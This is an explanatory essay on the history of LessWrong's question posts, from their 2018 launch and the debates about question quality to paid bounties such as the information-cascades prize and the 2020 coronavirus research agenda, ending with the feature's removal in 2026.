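# LessWrong question posts as a way to coordinate research

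## What question posts are and what they were meant to do

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others started writing in 2006 on a group blog called *Overcoming Bias*; Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and a nonprofit now runs it on donations. Members write posts, often long ones, and other members comment and vote on them. Rationality and artificial intelligence are the usual subjects, though almost any topic is allowed.

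In December 2018 the LessWrong team added question posts, a new type of post that asks something instead of explaining or arguing. The page for each question separates answers, which are replies that try to settle the question by themselves, from comments. The team called the feature Open Questions, or Q&A. It used the same name for a more ambitious platform that it hoped would grow out of the feature, where volunteers anywhere could take on pieces of serious research. Team members Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, and Ruben Bloom, who posts as Ruby, did much of the explaining in public.

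Question posts lasted about seven and a half years. In August 2026, a user asked in *Are questions allowed on LessWrong?* where on the site questions belonged. Others looked for the button that creates a question and found it gone. The newest question was from 7 July 2026. According to the explanation they found, the feature had made the interface too complicated.

### The feature at launch

In *LW Update 2018-12-06*, Raemon (2018) presented the first version of question posts as the minimum that would work. Any logged-in user could choose "ask a question" from the user menu. This created a post flagged as a question, which appeared in the same lists as every other post.

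Readers could respond with an answer or a comment. An answer was supposed to resolve the question so thoroughly that someone who read only the question and that answer would have a fairly complete understanding of the matter. Comments were for everything else, including asking what the question meant, objecting that it rested on a conceptual mistake, or adding a thought that did not fit the answer format. Readers could also comment on an answer, but the page showed only the top three of these comments until someone expanded the rest. The page got a table of contents once the question had an answer.

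People did not always keep answers and comments separate, even at the start. Within a few weeks, a user reported seeing comments that were clearly answers, and could not tell whether the interface had confused the people who wrote them or whether "answer" sounded too grand for what they had to offer.

LessWrong moderators review each new post and either promote it to the frontpage, the list visitors see by default, or leave it on the author's personal blog, where readers find it only by changing a setting or looking for it. To reach the frontpage, a post should be relevant to the site's main interests, should not depend on recent events, and should try to explain more than to persuade. The same test applied to questions, and Raemon summed it up for them as "productive, well-specified and not-too-political".

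The team planned to add several more features. Askers would be able to mark one answer as successful, although the team had not decided whether the asker was the right judge. They would also be able to attach smaller questions to larger ones. The team might add research agendas, which Raemon compared to the site's sequences (ordered sets of posts), but for unsolved problems. The home page would also get a section for questions.

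The team delivered some of this quickly. A second *LW Update* that month introduced a separate page listing the latest questions, and the redesign in *LW Update 2019-04-02* (2019) simplified the frontpage partly to make room for features such as Q&A. But the team had still not built the button for marking a question answered when the smaller, attached questions arrived in 2019, so readers had no quick way to tell settled questions from open ones.

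### What the team wanted from it

Raemon had explained the reasons for question posts in November 2018, in *Upcoming: Open Questions*. Writers on LessWrong chose topics out of their own curiosity and had little idea how many other people cared. A question shows writers that at least one person wants an answer, and its votes show roughly how many others do. Raemon also wanted to change what people did on the site by default, which too often felt like "nerds hanging out on the internet" rather than solving a problem. Asking a question would also be easier than writing an essay, so newcomers could start there. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, released the same type of post, and *Forum update* puts the benefit to newcomers first among the team's reasons.

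In the comments on *Upcoming*, a reader asked whether people could already post questions by putting "[Open Question]" in the title. A team member replied that they could but mostly didn't, because the existing editor gave the impression that a post should be three pages long. The team member added that people upvote posts that teach them something, which questions seldom do, so questions ranked low. If questions had a separate category, voters could judge them by whether they wanted to know the answer.

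In the same reply, the team member also considered what happens after the discussion. An ordinary post that asks a question collects a comment thread perhaps five times as long as it needs to be. The asker, who followed the discussion, may be satisfied, but nobody will want to link to the thread two years later. Having a distinct answer gives people a reason to condense the thread. It also makes it practical to pay for answers, since anyone offering a prize has to be able to separate answers from chatter and say when the question has closed. The team member's model was famous open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which give researchers across a field a shared list of what they don't know and a way to notice when they have learned something.

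By June 2019 the ambitions for question posts had grown. Bloom, writing as Ruby, argued that humanity's hardest problems are problems of knowing what to do, and described Open Questions as one possible "technology" for knowing more, in the broad sense that includes libraries and peer review. The platform was meant to give the community a way to agree on which questions mattered most, which it lacked. It would also let people contribute without being hired by research organisations, which hire very few people. Much of the community's research at the time sat in private documents, but work on the platform would accumulate in a public record that others could build on.

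Raemon's November aims were modest enough that a button and a well-placed list might achieve them. Bloom's aims depended on strangers spending days or weeks on somebody else's problem. In the June post, Bloom named as a primary uncertainty whether enough people would be willing and able to do the research, and raised the possibility of a training programme to produce such people.

### Why not Quora or Stack Exchange

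A reader asked the team for the business case for another question-and-answer site when several already existed. Bloom's main reason was the size of the questions. People on Quora or Stack Exchange mostly answer in one sitting, from what they already know. Bloom wanted questions that belong in research agendas, and knew of no platform built around people doing serious research to answer a question, though he thought some mathematics sites might come close. Bloom also expected better work from people who shared LessWrong's habits, such as putting numbers on beliefs and making rough quantitative estimates, and wanted the team to control which questions the site recommends, what it rewards, and how big questions are broken into smaller ones. Unlike a commercial site, a nonprofit doesn't have to earn money from its visitors' attention and only has to convince its funders.

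Raemon's reasons overlapped with these but started from the forum's own needs. Quora then encouraged short, pointed questions, whereas an asker on LessWrong could take several paragraphs to explain why a question mattered. Raemon thought that writing a good answer should eventually feel like writing a post. Raemon was also thinking of lean years such as 2016, when many of the people with good ideas were busy with things other than blogging, and a stock of visible questions might keep others writing.

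Raemon guessed that over five years, nudges and incentives would produce only one to four extra people who would go on to answer the hard questions, and was more hopeful that small questions would change the mood of the site. A sceptical commenter thought money and incentives were a smaller obstacle than finding problems and dividing them into parts that a smart, interested person with no prior involvement could work on.

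*Review of Q&A* (Bloom, 2019), an internal memo from March that the team later made public, described the vision as people with large questions splitting off parts for others to research. But the feature looked like Quora, so people used it like Quora. Of the 94 questions published in the first three months, the great majority asked for things like advice, recommendations and opinions. Airbnb had to teach customers a kind of transaction they had never thought of, and Bloom compared LessWrong's task to that, but LessWrong had to do it with a page that looked like sites people already knew.

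### Splitting a question into parts

For strangers to share the research, somebody had to divide it up. In the comments on *Upcoming*, one reader proposed a tree of sub-questions and used an arithmetic problem to show how it would work.

In the commenter's example, user Z asks for the value of (2+3)\*(4+5)+6\*7. User A knows that 2+3 is 5 and posts a "split", a proposal for dividing up the remaining work. It contains four smaller questions: what is 4+5, what is 6\*7, what is 5 times the first result, and what is the sum of the second and third results? Users B, F and G answer the first three with 9, 42 and 45. The commenter left the last answer blank, but it is 87.

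Meanwhile, user C has started from the other end. C knows that 6\*7 is 42, so C only needs to find (2+3)\*(4+5) and add it to 42. User D takes that product and splits it further by expanding the brackets into 2\*4+2\*5+3\*4+3\*5. User E works out the four terms as 8, 10, 12 and 15. These sum to 45, so C also gets 87.

Each user in the example does no more than one easy task, and most never need to look at the whole expression. The tree can hold two competing ways of dividing the problem. It also records which questions depend on others (G cannot multiply by 5 until B has added 4 and 5). Arithmetic suits this method especially well because anyone can check that answering A's four questions gives the value of the original expression. With a question about history or charity, nobody knows in advance whether answering the parts will answer the whole, and a bad split could lead several people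 to do work that settles nothing. A team member replied that something like this would eventually be desirable, but was much less sure of the details and feared that the interface would become too complex.

In 2019 the team built something simpler, a button on a question page that created a "related question" linked to the original. Related questions could have related questions of their own. The team considered making this the default way to respond, ahead of answering, because people seemed to rush to answer hard questions when they should have been breaking them down, but decided against it.

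*What is this new (?) Less Wrong feature?* (Achmiz, 2019) asked about an unexplained field, "hidden related question", that had appeared in the post editor. Raemon replied that the team had released the field by mistake. The team had been quietly testing related questions for some weeks, mostly on its own questions, and wanted to make it easy for someone to generate twenty sub-questions while thinking a problem through. That many new questions would swamp the frontpage, so the software kept them out of the main lists. They still appeared on the author's profile, in the feed of recent discussion and on the questions page. Raemon's main example was Bloom's question about what is definitely possible in space colonisation, which had eight related questions.

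In *How to handle large numbers of questions*, the developer working on the feature was already asking readers about a problem with visibility. Related questions would either get too little for the right people to find them, or so much that they crowded out other posts. Letting askers choose which ones appeared on the home page helped only somewhat. One reader suggested no longer relying on the home page and instead encouraging people to discover questions by following links from page to page, as they do on TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices. The developer liked the idea but did not know how to get people into the habit.

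The related questions went mostly unseen. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, complained under Raemon's launch post that their visibility was "way too low". They did not appear on the front page, and the person who had asked the parent question was not notified of them. On the parent question's page, only their titles appeared, which were easier to miss than a comment, and readers had to click through to see any text. Raemon agreed that the feature was not really serving its purpose and suggested either making related questions more prominent or deprecating them, since their purpose was oddly specific and Raemon was no longer sure they had been worth the effort. Wei Dai saw no reason not to try making them more prominent first, apart from other uses the team might have for the time.

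The complaint concerns the purpose of posting sub-questions on a forum, which was that somebody else might answer them. The measure that protected the frontpage also kept them from most of the people who could.

### How to ask

Raemon wanted people to feel free to ask anything from what caused the scientific revolution to "wtf is Moloch?" (Moloch, from an essay by Scott Alexander, is the forum's name for competition that drives everyone toward a result nobody wants). The launch post suggested that askers use the text under the title to say what they had read and which part had lost them, what they currently believed, and what detail confused them. Someone who knows that the asker has already read the standard paper can start from where the asker got lost. *Upcoming* also requires that the question be defined well enough to make clear what counts as an answer. This mattered more because the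 team expected to let askers judge the answers.

An example from the 2026 thread follows one half of this advice better than the other. The user who started *Are questions allowed on LessWrong?* described the kind of question they wanted to post. If Alice knows far more physics than the asker and gives some claim a 90% chance, that is evidence for the claim. But if the asker simply averages their own view toward the experts', they seem to count the same evidence several times, because the experts share it. The asker wanted a cleaner way to think about deferring to people. The example states the asker's belief and exactly where they are confused, but it is much less clear what answer would satisfy them, since "cleaner" could mean a formula, a rule of thumb or a reading list.

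For research questions, the second half is harder, as a question from the feature's first month shows: "Does anti-malaria charity destroy the local anti-malaria industry?" Worded this way, it invites theory, and a clever person could argue without doing any research that free bed nets do or don't undercut the people who sell them. A commenter in *Thoughts on Q&A so far?* suggested what seemed the obvious sub-question, which local anti-malaria organisations exist in malaria-prone regions. A stranger with a search engine and a free weekend could start listing them. The next step would be to ask how the companies and nonprofits on the list have grown or shrunk over the past decade. Neither step would prove that charity caused any change, since a firm can fail for many reasons, but people arguing about causes would at least have data to explain.

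The commenter took the same approach to a question about what usually happens to social movements, where the first step was to find a reasonably representative list of movements, including some that did not survive. The commenter guessed that the default framing led people to ask what they could easily reason about from an armchair, when they should have asked how best to approach the problem.

Official advice did not go much beyond the launch post. One early user asked the team to display the guidelines for answers above the answer box, as it already did with the guidelines for comments. The *LessWrong FAQ*, which Bloom first published in June 2019, covers posting, voting and moderation in detail but does not explain how to word a question. Users in the 2026 thread worked out their own norm, which was to spend up to twenty minutes asking an AI model such as Claude Fable or ChatGPT Sol, notice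 what still felt unanswered, and write about that. The original poster compared this to the older expectation on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, that people would search Google before asking.

### Rules or filters

Users were already arguing about the quality of questions at the end of December 2018, when the team asked for feedback in *Thoughts on Q&A so far?*. The user namespace found most questions either quite good or "stunningly mediocre". The good examples were how academia made sure papers were correct in the early 20th century, how old smallpox is, and what self-help had helped people. The weak ones were what it means to believe a thing to be true, in what ways holidays are good, and when to wear sunscreen. Although namespace accepted that wearing sunscreen involves a decision under risk, so do thousands of small things in life, and namespace didn't think that alone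 made it a subject for LessWrong.

As a remedy, namespace wanted a written statement of what questions are for, with examples, strict enough that a member could point to it when telling someone that their question did not belong or how to improve it. Namespace argued that good principles should exclude even some things that would do a little good, because otherwise the doubtful cases come to dominate.

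Raemon preferred to let people post freely and sort afterwards, because a lot of progress depends on people following their curiosity, and a rule that discourages weak questions will also discourage some odd and valuable ones. Raemon thought the real problem was that the site gave every acceptable question the same prominence as a full post. Tighter standards for the frontpage, or separate sections by topic, would fix that. Raemon also disputed the examples. The sunscreen question is far from the forum's core topics, but answering it well takes some skill in weighing evidence, and that skill is a reason someone might come to LessWrong. Another participant had found the holidays question quite useful.

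Raemon and namespace would both have accepted a higher bar for the frontpage, but they disagreed about whether a question below the bar should be politely refused or just shown to fewer people. By itself, namespace's standard would not have done much to bring in research, since a request for self-help recommendations met it. Raemon's position prevailed at least in that anyone could still post any question to a personal blog.

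Another user in the thread raised a problem that neither rules nor filters would solve. Promoting a question to the frontpage gets it noticed, but most people who see it there never come back to read the answers. Anyone who wants an audience therefore has to answer fast, and someone who spends a week doing the reading first will find few readers left. The user suggested waiting a week or so and then promoting the best answers.

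## What people asked in 2019, and what happened when answers were paid

The *Review of Q&A* (Ruby, 2019), which Bloom posted under the name Ruby, gives figures for the first 94 days of question posts, up to 11 March. In that time, 59 people, including some of the LessWrong team, published 94 questions, an average of one a day. Another 20 questions were in draft. The published questions received 191 answers from 117 people, about two answers per question. Counting comments as well, 226 accounts took part.

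Ruby, then on a trial period with the team, was trying to work out whether question posts could produce serious research on a large scale. That depended more on what the questions asked than on how many there were. Ruby sorted them into seven rough kinds, listed here from most to least common.

| Kind of question | An example |
|---|---|
| Recommendations, feedback and personal experience | Which self-help has helped you? |
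| Personal advice | How to improve one's English pronunciation |
| Concepts, philosophy and theory | What the components of intellectual honesty are |
| Opinions | How OpenAI's new language model affects estimates of when advanced AI will arrive |
| Help with studying a topic | Some concrete problems about logical counterfactuals (reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true) |
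| General research and literature reviews | How large an area the biggest possible cobalt bomb would cover with fallout |
| Open research | How gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, interacts with Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it) |

The order also runs roughly from easy to hard. At the hard end, Ruby counted "no more than a couple dozen" solid research-like questions, at most about a quarter of the total. Of these, about ten or fewer were pure research questions, the kind Ruby would call serious intellectual progress. The team and its friends had asked around half of those ten, so everyone else on the forum had asked perhaps five in three months.

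### Why research questions were scarce

Ruby thought the feature was doing very well with the common kinds of questions, which people had been asking for years on Facebook, Reddit and mailing lists. People can write these questions in a few paragraphs, and many readers can answer them from what they already know, as on Quora.

A research question can take a long time to explain, and few readers have the skills to answer it. Even those readers have to do research first, unless one of them happens to be an expert in that niche. Ruby concluded that asking and answering research questions was a different activity from the one people were used to.

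This left each side waiting for the other. Researchers won't write up a difficult question without some reason to expect a good answer, and one disappointing attempt makes them even less willing. People who could answer won't make a habit of doing research for a site where most of the questions are about things like English pronunciation and freeze-dried mussel powder (both Ruby's examples).

Even a finished answer might not save the asker much work. A mathematician can check a proof, but it is harder to tell whether a stranger's literature review has missed the most important paper. Ruby suspected that checking could take a significant fraction of the effort of the research itself. If a review takes ten hours to write and four to check, the asker saves at most six hours, minus the time spent explaining the question and answering requests for clarification, which increase when several people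 work on it.

Ruby also doubted that researchers had questions suited to posting. Many have a deep, vague question, and the specific one they could post is only a piece of it. One person Ruby talked to wanted somebody to become an expert on a topic and then be available to answer lots of questions about it. In *List of Q&A Assumptions and Uncertainties* (2019), written the next day, Ruby was unsure whether significant research can be split into discrete questions at all. Ruby also didn't know how many people were qualified to answer, how many believed they were, and how much those two groups overlapped.

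Ruby's simplest remedy was to pay people. The closest model was Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions. But Kaggle can score entries objectively, and people who don't win still gain skills and a ranking that may help their careers. Ruby expected bounties for research to be "a tough uphill battle" and thought the first few successes would be the hardest. After that, the team could show those successes to other researchers.

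### The information-cascades bounty

On 13 March 2019, the user jacobjacob and Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, posted a question about information cascades. A cascade happens when people adopt each other's beliefs without passing on the evidence, until a belief has far more support than the evidence justifies.

Their example came from a 2009 case study by Greenberg. An author finds a few papers suggesting that a protein, β-amyloid, injures the muscles of patients with a rare disease, and some that suggest otherwise. The author repeats the claim with some caution. Someone else cites that author without checking the original evidence, and others do the same. Eventually the claim appears as common knowledge in hundreds of papers, although nobody has lied or added any evidence for it.

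The askers understood the idea but did not know how to quantify the harm, or how to compare fixing cascades with other ways of improving a community. They had spent about ten hours on this and posted their results as answers, including a model in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet for uncertain quantities. They also divided the work between a main question and a few related ones, one of them about how to respond to cascades. They described this as an experiment to see how much others could build on a preliminary search.

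The askers promised a pool of at least $25 for each answer and comment posted before 13 May, with the guarantee capped at $800. Ten contributions would guarantee $250, and 32 would guarantee the full $800. The askers would divide the pool according to how valuable they found each contribution, so nobody could know beforehand what an answer would earn.

Jan Kulveit, who knew the relevant parts of network science, objected to the project as it first appeared. A large literature on how things spread through networks already existed, mostly under names other than "information cascades". Kulveit guessed that it represented more than 2,000 years of combined work by researchers, many of them very good, and thought it would be better to study it with some humility than to reinvent it on LessWrong.

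jacobjacob replied that they had no wish to reinvent it. They wanted to apply what was known to particular problems, especially in forecasting, and would happily pay someone who could review the literature more efficiently than they could. Testing whether question posts could arrange such a trade was part of the point. Kulveit explained that the phrases about reasoning quantitatively and building together had sounded like a call for original research, and jacobjacob added a sentence saying that summaries were welcome too. Pace went further and said that someone who turned existing theory into a complete account of cascades among scientists and forecasters could have the entire prize.

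In the theory, networks fall into "universality classes", groups that behave alike even when their details differ. Kulveit suggested that someone who knows how individual forecasters influence each other could work out which class their community belongs to and predict how large its cascades will be. Kulveit also proposed an experiment in which some forecasters would see slightly falsified versions of other people's predictions, and researchers would compare their forecasts with those of a control group.

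jacobjacob and Pace paid out the full $800 in six awards.

| Recipient | Award | Main reasons the askers gave |
|---|---|---|
| rossry | $250 | Found relevant work in economics and distilled a technical paper |
| Jan Kulveit | $200 | Summarised what network science could offer and tried to apply it to forecasting |
| David Manheim | $150 | Gave evidence about cascades among forecasters and discussed how to interpret it |
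| Pablo | $100 | Compiled and linked the literature in two answers |
| David Manheim | $50 | Gave a practical example of something like a cascade, with a game for practising how to respond |
| Michael McLaren | $50 | Distilled a technical paper and described a mechanism relevant to intellectual progress |

Of the $800 awarded, $600 went to rossry, Kulveit, Pablo and McLaren, partly for finding or summarising existing work. The answer that won Manheim's larger award also drew on published research. Improving the quantitative model was not among the reasons given for any award, although the askers had listed it among the work they most wanted.

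The money could still have been well spent. The askers thought Kulveit had answered at least ten times faster than they could have, since it could have taken a non-expert several hours just to discover that they were searching for the wrong keyword. They noted that universities reward surprising new results more than clear summaries, which leaves summaries short of funding. jacobjacob and Pace also found rossry's answer, which received the largest award, practical enough that it gave jacobjacob new ideas for forecasting tournaments with different incentives.

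The discussion also improved an answer. Manheim had argued that cascades were probably not the main problem among forecasters, because averaged forecasts had become more accurate when researchers pushed them closer to 0% or 100%. If forecasters had mostly been copying each other, their average should already have been too confident. Another user replied that, according to more recent data, the improvement had been a fluke. Manheim agreed that it might have been and explained how. If 90% is the right forecast for an event, someone who says 95% will score better nine times out of ten but worse on average, and a tournament with few questions may not include a case where the event doesn't happen.

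Still, the experiment did not overcome the problem Ruby had diagnosed. The best-paid contributors seem to have answered largely from what they already knew. Kulveit and Manheim, who received half the money between them, both said they were too busy to do much more. A bounty of this size could get an expert to spend an hour or so on the problem, but there is little sign that it persuaded anyone to spend days on it.

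### What an uncertain payment is worth

Raemon asked LessWrong's readers what it would take for them personally to answer serious questions regularly. Some questions would need an afternoon and others weeks or months. Raemon thought people could take on the longest ones only if the money was reliable enough for them to leave their job or move to a more flexible one.

One reader guessed that they would have a 20% chance of winning any given bounty, so it would have to be five times what they would accept as guaranteed pay. For a question that took a full eight-hour day, they wanted about $1,800, which is equivalent to a guaranteed $360, or $45 an hour. The $1,800 already allowed for the value they would get from the work besides the money. Without that, the figure would be closer to $2,500.

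In general, someone who wants *w* for the work and has a probability *p* of being paid needs a bounty of *w*/*p*. Ruby's list of uncertainties includes a harsher example, in which people value a $500 bounty at around $50. That corresponds to a one-in-ten chance of being paid, and $50 buys a little over an hour of work at $45 an hour. Another commenter pointed out that people who live on their savings may want still more, because they can't afford to lose several times in a row. The same commenter thought an open market might get around this by finding someone whose time was cheaper.

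The multiplier also makes the asker pay for wasted effort. Suppose five people each spend a day on the question and one wins the $1,800. The asker has paid for five days of work. If all five did the same literature search, four of those days were wasted. If each did a different part, the asker may have got good value, but only one of the five is paid. For this reason a team member preferred to divide a fixed sum among everyone who had helped, including whoever first broke a confusing question into clearer ones. jacobjacob and Pace had done roughly that, and their six awards averaged about $133, or three hours at the reader's rate.

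Not everyone did this calculation. Another reader would answer a question that took an afternoon for interest and karma, the forum's score for votes received, and thought hundreds of dollars might be enough for weeks or months of work on an interesting subject. Someone who had won several earlier bounties described several motives. A prize of less than $100 was a chance to show off research skills and learn something. One of the larger AI prizes drew attention to ideas the winner already had or planned to write about anyway, and another got many people discussing the same proposal at once. The winner also said that winning a prize sounded better to friends than taking part in an online forum.

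One question on Ruby's list was whether cash works because it makes the effort worthwhile or because it proves that the asker cares. The winner's account supports the second explanation for small prizes, but it gives much less reason to think that a small prize could pay for a month of dull work.

### Bounties or a marketplace

In the review, Ruby proposed that LessWrong could instead run a marketplace for intellectual labour, since people who pay for research are already close to hiring someone. People looking for work would create profiles with their CVs, karma and past answers. Someone who needed help could post a task and invite offers, or look through the profiles and contact a person privately.

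Both sides would agree on payment before the work began, which would remove the multiplier. The person hiring could choose someone they trusted and would not have to publish an unfinished research question. The two could talk as often as they needed and work in a shared document, without writing up the results for the public. The marketplace would also be easier to start, since the team could collect several dozen profiles before approaching any well-known researchers, and being listed would not commit anyone to work. In June, Ruby still listed the marketplace as something LessWrong might build, for tasks ranging from proofreading to full-blown research.

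A commenter on the review argued for bounties over hiring, which requires finding someone competent, agreeing on what counts as finished, and supervising the work. With a bounty, the asker posts a question and pays for the best answer, choosing among competing answers instead of screening candidates. The asker has to pay more to make up for the risk, but the commenter thought this well worth it for people who had money and disliked managing others. If no competent answers came in, the asker would still learn that the question was harder than it looked.

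The commenter was confident they could tell good answers from bad ones, and had proposed questions that a smart non-expert could answer without much feedback. Ruby was worried about questions whose answers are hard to judge. Experience in software suggests that both could be right about their own cases. In *On bounties*, Zuegel (2020) recommended bounties for "well-scoped, low-context work" such as penetration testing, where an outsider tries to break into a computer system. The goal is clear, and the tester is better off working without the system's builders, as a real attacker would. Zuegel was less optimistic about bounties for ambiguous work.

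Another commenter suggested fixing the uncertainty within the bounty system by letting an answerer reserve the first chance to answer. The answerer would add, say, 20% of the bounty to the pot, and would lose that money if the asker rejected the answer. The commenter then noticed that a dishonest asker could reject a good answer, copy it and keep the deposit. Someone other than the asker would therefore have to judge the answer, which brings back the work of checking.

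Ruby acknowledged that a marketplace could have problems too. Vetting strangers might be too much trouble for a small task, and there will be few tasks to post if research is hard to divide. The two systems could also be combined. An asker who liked somebody's public answer could hire them to continue, or pay a lower rate for private work in return for letting it be published on LessWrong.

### Would money spoil the forum?

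Under Raemon's question, one commenter asked the team to keep money out of LessWrong entirely. They said social and intellectual rewards were working well, and that thinking of the forum as a commercial site would put them off even the free parts. They also didn't expect to be paid, because they didn't trust anyone to define a task clearly enough or to prevent hidden competition for it. They thought finding a person with the right skills was a bigger obstacle than motivating that person.

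Raemon replied that people seemed unwilling to answer questions beyond a certain complexity without a bounty, and that several bounties had already produced good discussions. Two of Raemon's three examples, a prize for work on AI alignment and a question about whether we could see distant aliens, were older than question posts, so people could already pay for answers without the new feature. Raemon was also less satisfied with the forum as it was, and feared that the lean years could return unless the team kept experimenting.

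The commenter was open to some experiments. Earlier prizes had been small enough to work like "a giant upvote", and the commenter had not seen anybody spend a day on an answer to win one. The commenter thought prizes large enough to pay for days or weeks of work would function differently, and that the team could test them by posting one typical job, managing it in Google Docs, and watching how people reacted before building anything. A commenter on Ruby's list similarly warned that start-ups often design elaborate incentives for a huge user base before checking that the basic product works. A team member answered that the team had been thinking about much more than incentives. Raemon accepted that the right amount of official support for bounties might be none, since some inconvenience would stop money from taking over.

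Paid questions remained uncommon. LessWrong's *Bounties (closed)* page lists 52 posts from November 2010 to January 2024, some of which only announce results, and only eight are question posts. Most of the rest are ordinary posts about things such as essay contests, book reviews and AI alignment prizes. The number of comments on the paid questions varied widely. A June 2019 question about whether weightlifting makes people more productive received 27 comments, while a June 2020 question offering a $100 bounty for ideas about contributing to the public good received one. In July 2021, jacobjacob offered $1,000 for an answer about how well extra vaccine doses worked against the delta variant of the coronavirus, and received 73 comments.

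## The coronavirus agenda of 2020 and the team's verdicts

In March 2020 the LessWrong team made the coronavirus its top priority and hired Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who posts as Elizabeth, to lead the forum's research on it. In mid-March, she and Oliver Habryka published the LessWrong Coronavirus Agenda, a list of the questions they most wanted answered, and asked anyone with the relevant skills to help.

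The coronavirus agenda was the team's most organised attempt to get volunteers to do research through questions, and the conditions looked good. Posts on the forum had alerted readers to the virus early, and a thread of practical advice had changed how some of them behaved. A fairly senior government official had told Elizabeth that they looked at LessWrong to see where everyone else would be in a few weeks. Readers already knew why the subject mattered, and many wanted the answers for themselves and their families.

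### How the agenda worked

Elizabeth hoped to help three groups: individuals deciding how to protect themselves, people making tools for those individuals (such as home-made ventilators), and institutions whose decisions affected many others. She picked out a few "spotlight questions" at a time because the full list of questions was overwhelmingly long and she saw benefits in having several people work on the same one. She expected to change them about once a week but would not promise to, because she did not know how many people would die in a given week, even to within a factor of ten.

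Some of the questions were specific. One was about the risk of standing four feet from an infected person during a five-minute conversation, and another was about the risk of picking up a grocery item that an infected person had shelved an hour before. Elizabeth had seen advice to store anywhere from two weeks' to nine months' worth of food, and wanted an estimate backed by a model. For other questions, such as how to convince people to act, it was unclear where a volunteer should start or when to stop.

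Readers suggested more questions. One posted over a dozen, on subjects from hospital capacity to mental health, and urged others to aim for quantity first. Another set a five-minute timer and kept going until they had eleven. Several of these suggestions soon appeared on the agenda.

### The spotlighted questions

Elizabeth reported on the first three spotlight questions on 23 March. The most successful was about what people should do once infected. A user called tragedyofthecomments wrote a good general answer, and Wei Dai added a speculative one that Elizabeth thought much more likely to be wrong but very valuable if right. She did more research herself and combined everything into a single answer, which two other users helped improve. This was close to what the team had imagined in 2018, with several people's partial work condensed into something a newcomer could use, but a paid coordinator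 had to do the condensing and some of the research.

The second question was how to estimate the number of people infected in an area. Elizabeth and Habryka wanted a dashboard that estimated true cases, since official figures counted only people who had tested positive. The agenda also asked for past figures broken down by region. Nothing they found satisfied both Elizabeth and Habryka. Plague Plus, which worked backwards from reported deaths, became the provisional winner, and a reader suggested a dataset from a company whose internet-connected thermometers revealed unusual numbers of fevers. The askers knew what they wanted well enough to reject every candidate, so the question was not too vague. The dashboard they wanted may not have existed, in which case somebody would have had to build it.

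The third question asked where people could give time or money to prevent deaths. The team collected readers' suggestions in a database of coronavirus links, but Elizabeth and Habryka found none that was both exciting and suitable for a broad audience. Elizabeth advised readers to look for "high context opportunities", which depend on knowing a particular project or situation and so can't be covered by a general answer.

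She took all three out of the spotlight, though they stayed open to new answers. A question about the basic science of the virus did not need to be spotlighted, because a lecture by the virologist Michael Emerman provisionally answered it. The lecture required a fair amount of biology knowledge, so she still wanted something for beginners.

Two new questions took their place. One was about the prognosis for an infected person, which the forum had tried to answer weeks earlier with less information. The other was about the economic effects of a quarantine lasting three weeks or three months. Elizabeth had made the quarantine question broad on purpose, partly because the right narrower questions weren't yet clear and partly because they would differ from place to place.

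The next update, on 31 March, added answers about prognosis. The economics question had some "great starts", but Elizabeth now called it "ultra-vague" and replaced it with three that were "mildly less vague". She published the update a day late because the new questions had used up her daily posting quota.

She also spotlighted a question asking for the costs, benefits and logistics of opening vaccine factories before anyone knew which vaccine would work. It had grown out of a comment by David Manheim, a winner of the information-cascades bounty, who had argued that governments and large companies should start building such factories at once. In the discussion that followed, one person thought manufacturers used eggs for nearly all vaccines, so a factory could switch between them within a couple of months. Another cited a book chapter showing that production methods differed greatly from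 one vaccine to the next. Others corrected details on both sides and pointed to the new mRNA vaccines, which might avoid the problem because the same production technology could be used for vaccines against several diseases.

In *LW Coronavirus Agenda Update 4/6* (2020), Elizabeth wrote that she had learned several things about vaccine factories from two users' answers. She retired the question because it had been "picked up by billionaire". Bill Gates was going to build factories for the seven leading vaccine candidates, as Manheim had suggested. She jokingly called this the best result for any question so far, "if you don't look too closely at causality". Nothing suggests that Gates had read the thread.

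The economics questions stayed for another week because progress on them was only incremental. Elizabeth also added a narrower question about whether people who receive a smaller initial dose of the virus become less ill. Zvi Mowshowitz, a regular writer on the forum, had published a post that relied on this assumption. If it was true, deliberate exposure to a small dose might be worth considering.

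### Why Elizabeth ended it

About six weeks after the team hired her, Elizabeth asked readers what LessWrong should do next. Her posts were getting fewer comments each day. People were asking fewer questions about the virus and more about other subjects, and adding to the links database with less urgency. She had noticed the same shift among people she knew, who had prepared in a rush and were now catching up with the rest of their lives.

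The replies disagreed about what the forum could contribute. One reader wanted a better model of how infections and deaths would develop, and thought LessWrong might be able to produce it. Another said they would need extraordinary evidence to believe that LessWrong could do better than epidemiologists, or could even recognise people who did. A third answered that academics were very smart but had to get their work through peer review, while amateurs in a hurry did not. The sceptic was puzzled that anyone would offer this as a reason to expect better work, and asked for a market where they could bet against the amateur modellers.

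Someone who had contributed to the earlier threads had a different complaint, and now thought contributing had been mostly a waste of time. They had posted links suggesting that exercise and high doses of vitamin D might harm people with the virus, but an overview on the site said both could be good. They weren't certain the links were right, but they thought LessWrong had so much poorly organised discussion of the virus that the evidence hadn't reached people reading the overview.

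A member of the team doubted that there was much more infrastructure to build for the virus and suggested returning to ordinary projects such as tagging and a wiki. Elizabeth then said she had been "sprinting madly" for six weeks and had reached her limit. She promised a retrospective and perhaps a second agenda, but she and the team had more pressing things to do, and she eventually posted a short comment instead of the retrospective.

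In this comment, Elizabeth described the project as an experiment. The team had hoped that the forum had a lot of unused research capacity and that some structure would put it to use. The agenda was meant to show people what was useful to research, reassure them that somebody would use their findings, and give them social encouragement. This "mostly did not pan out". Elizabeth thought that she and others had done useful research in those weeks, but the questions she asked "tended to be answered by only me".

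Her updates credit other people with some answers, so "tended to" does not mean "always". They also mention substantial work that did not come from the spotlight questions, including a 22-page document by four people on the biology, economics and logistics of testing, and an introduction to oxygen treatment by Sarah Constantin. People were willing to research the virus, then, but they mostly chose their own subjects. The agenda was meant to direct that effort towards the questions she and Habryka considered most important, and it had little success.

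Elizabeth still thought the experiment was well worth running. It taught the team a lot about the infrastructure needed for coordinated research and led to some changes to question posts. She stopped it because, after six weeks, it was not achieving its stated goal and she had not found anything clearly valuable to turn it into.

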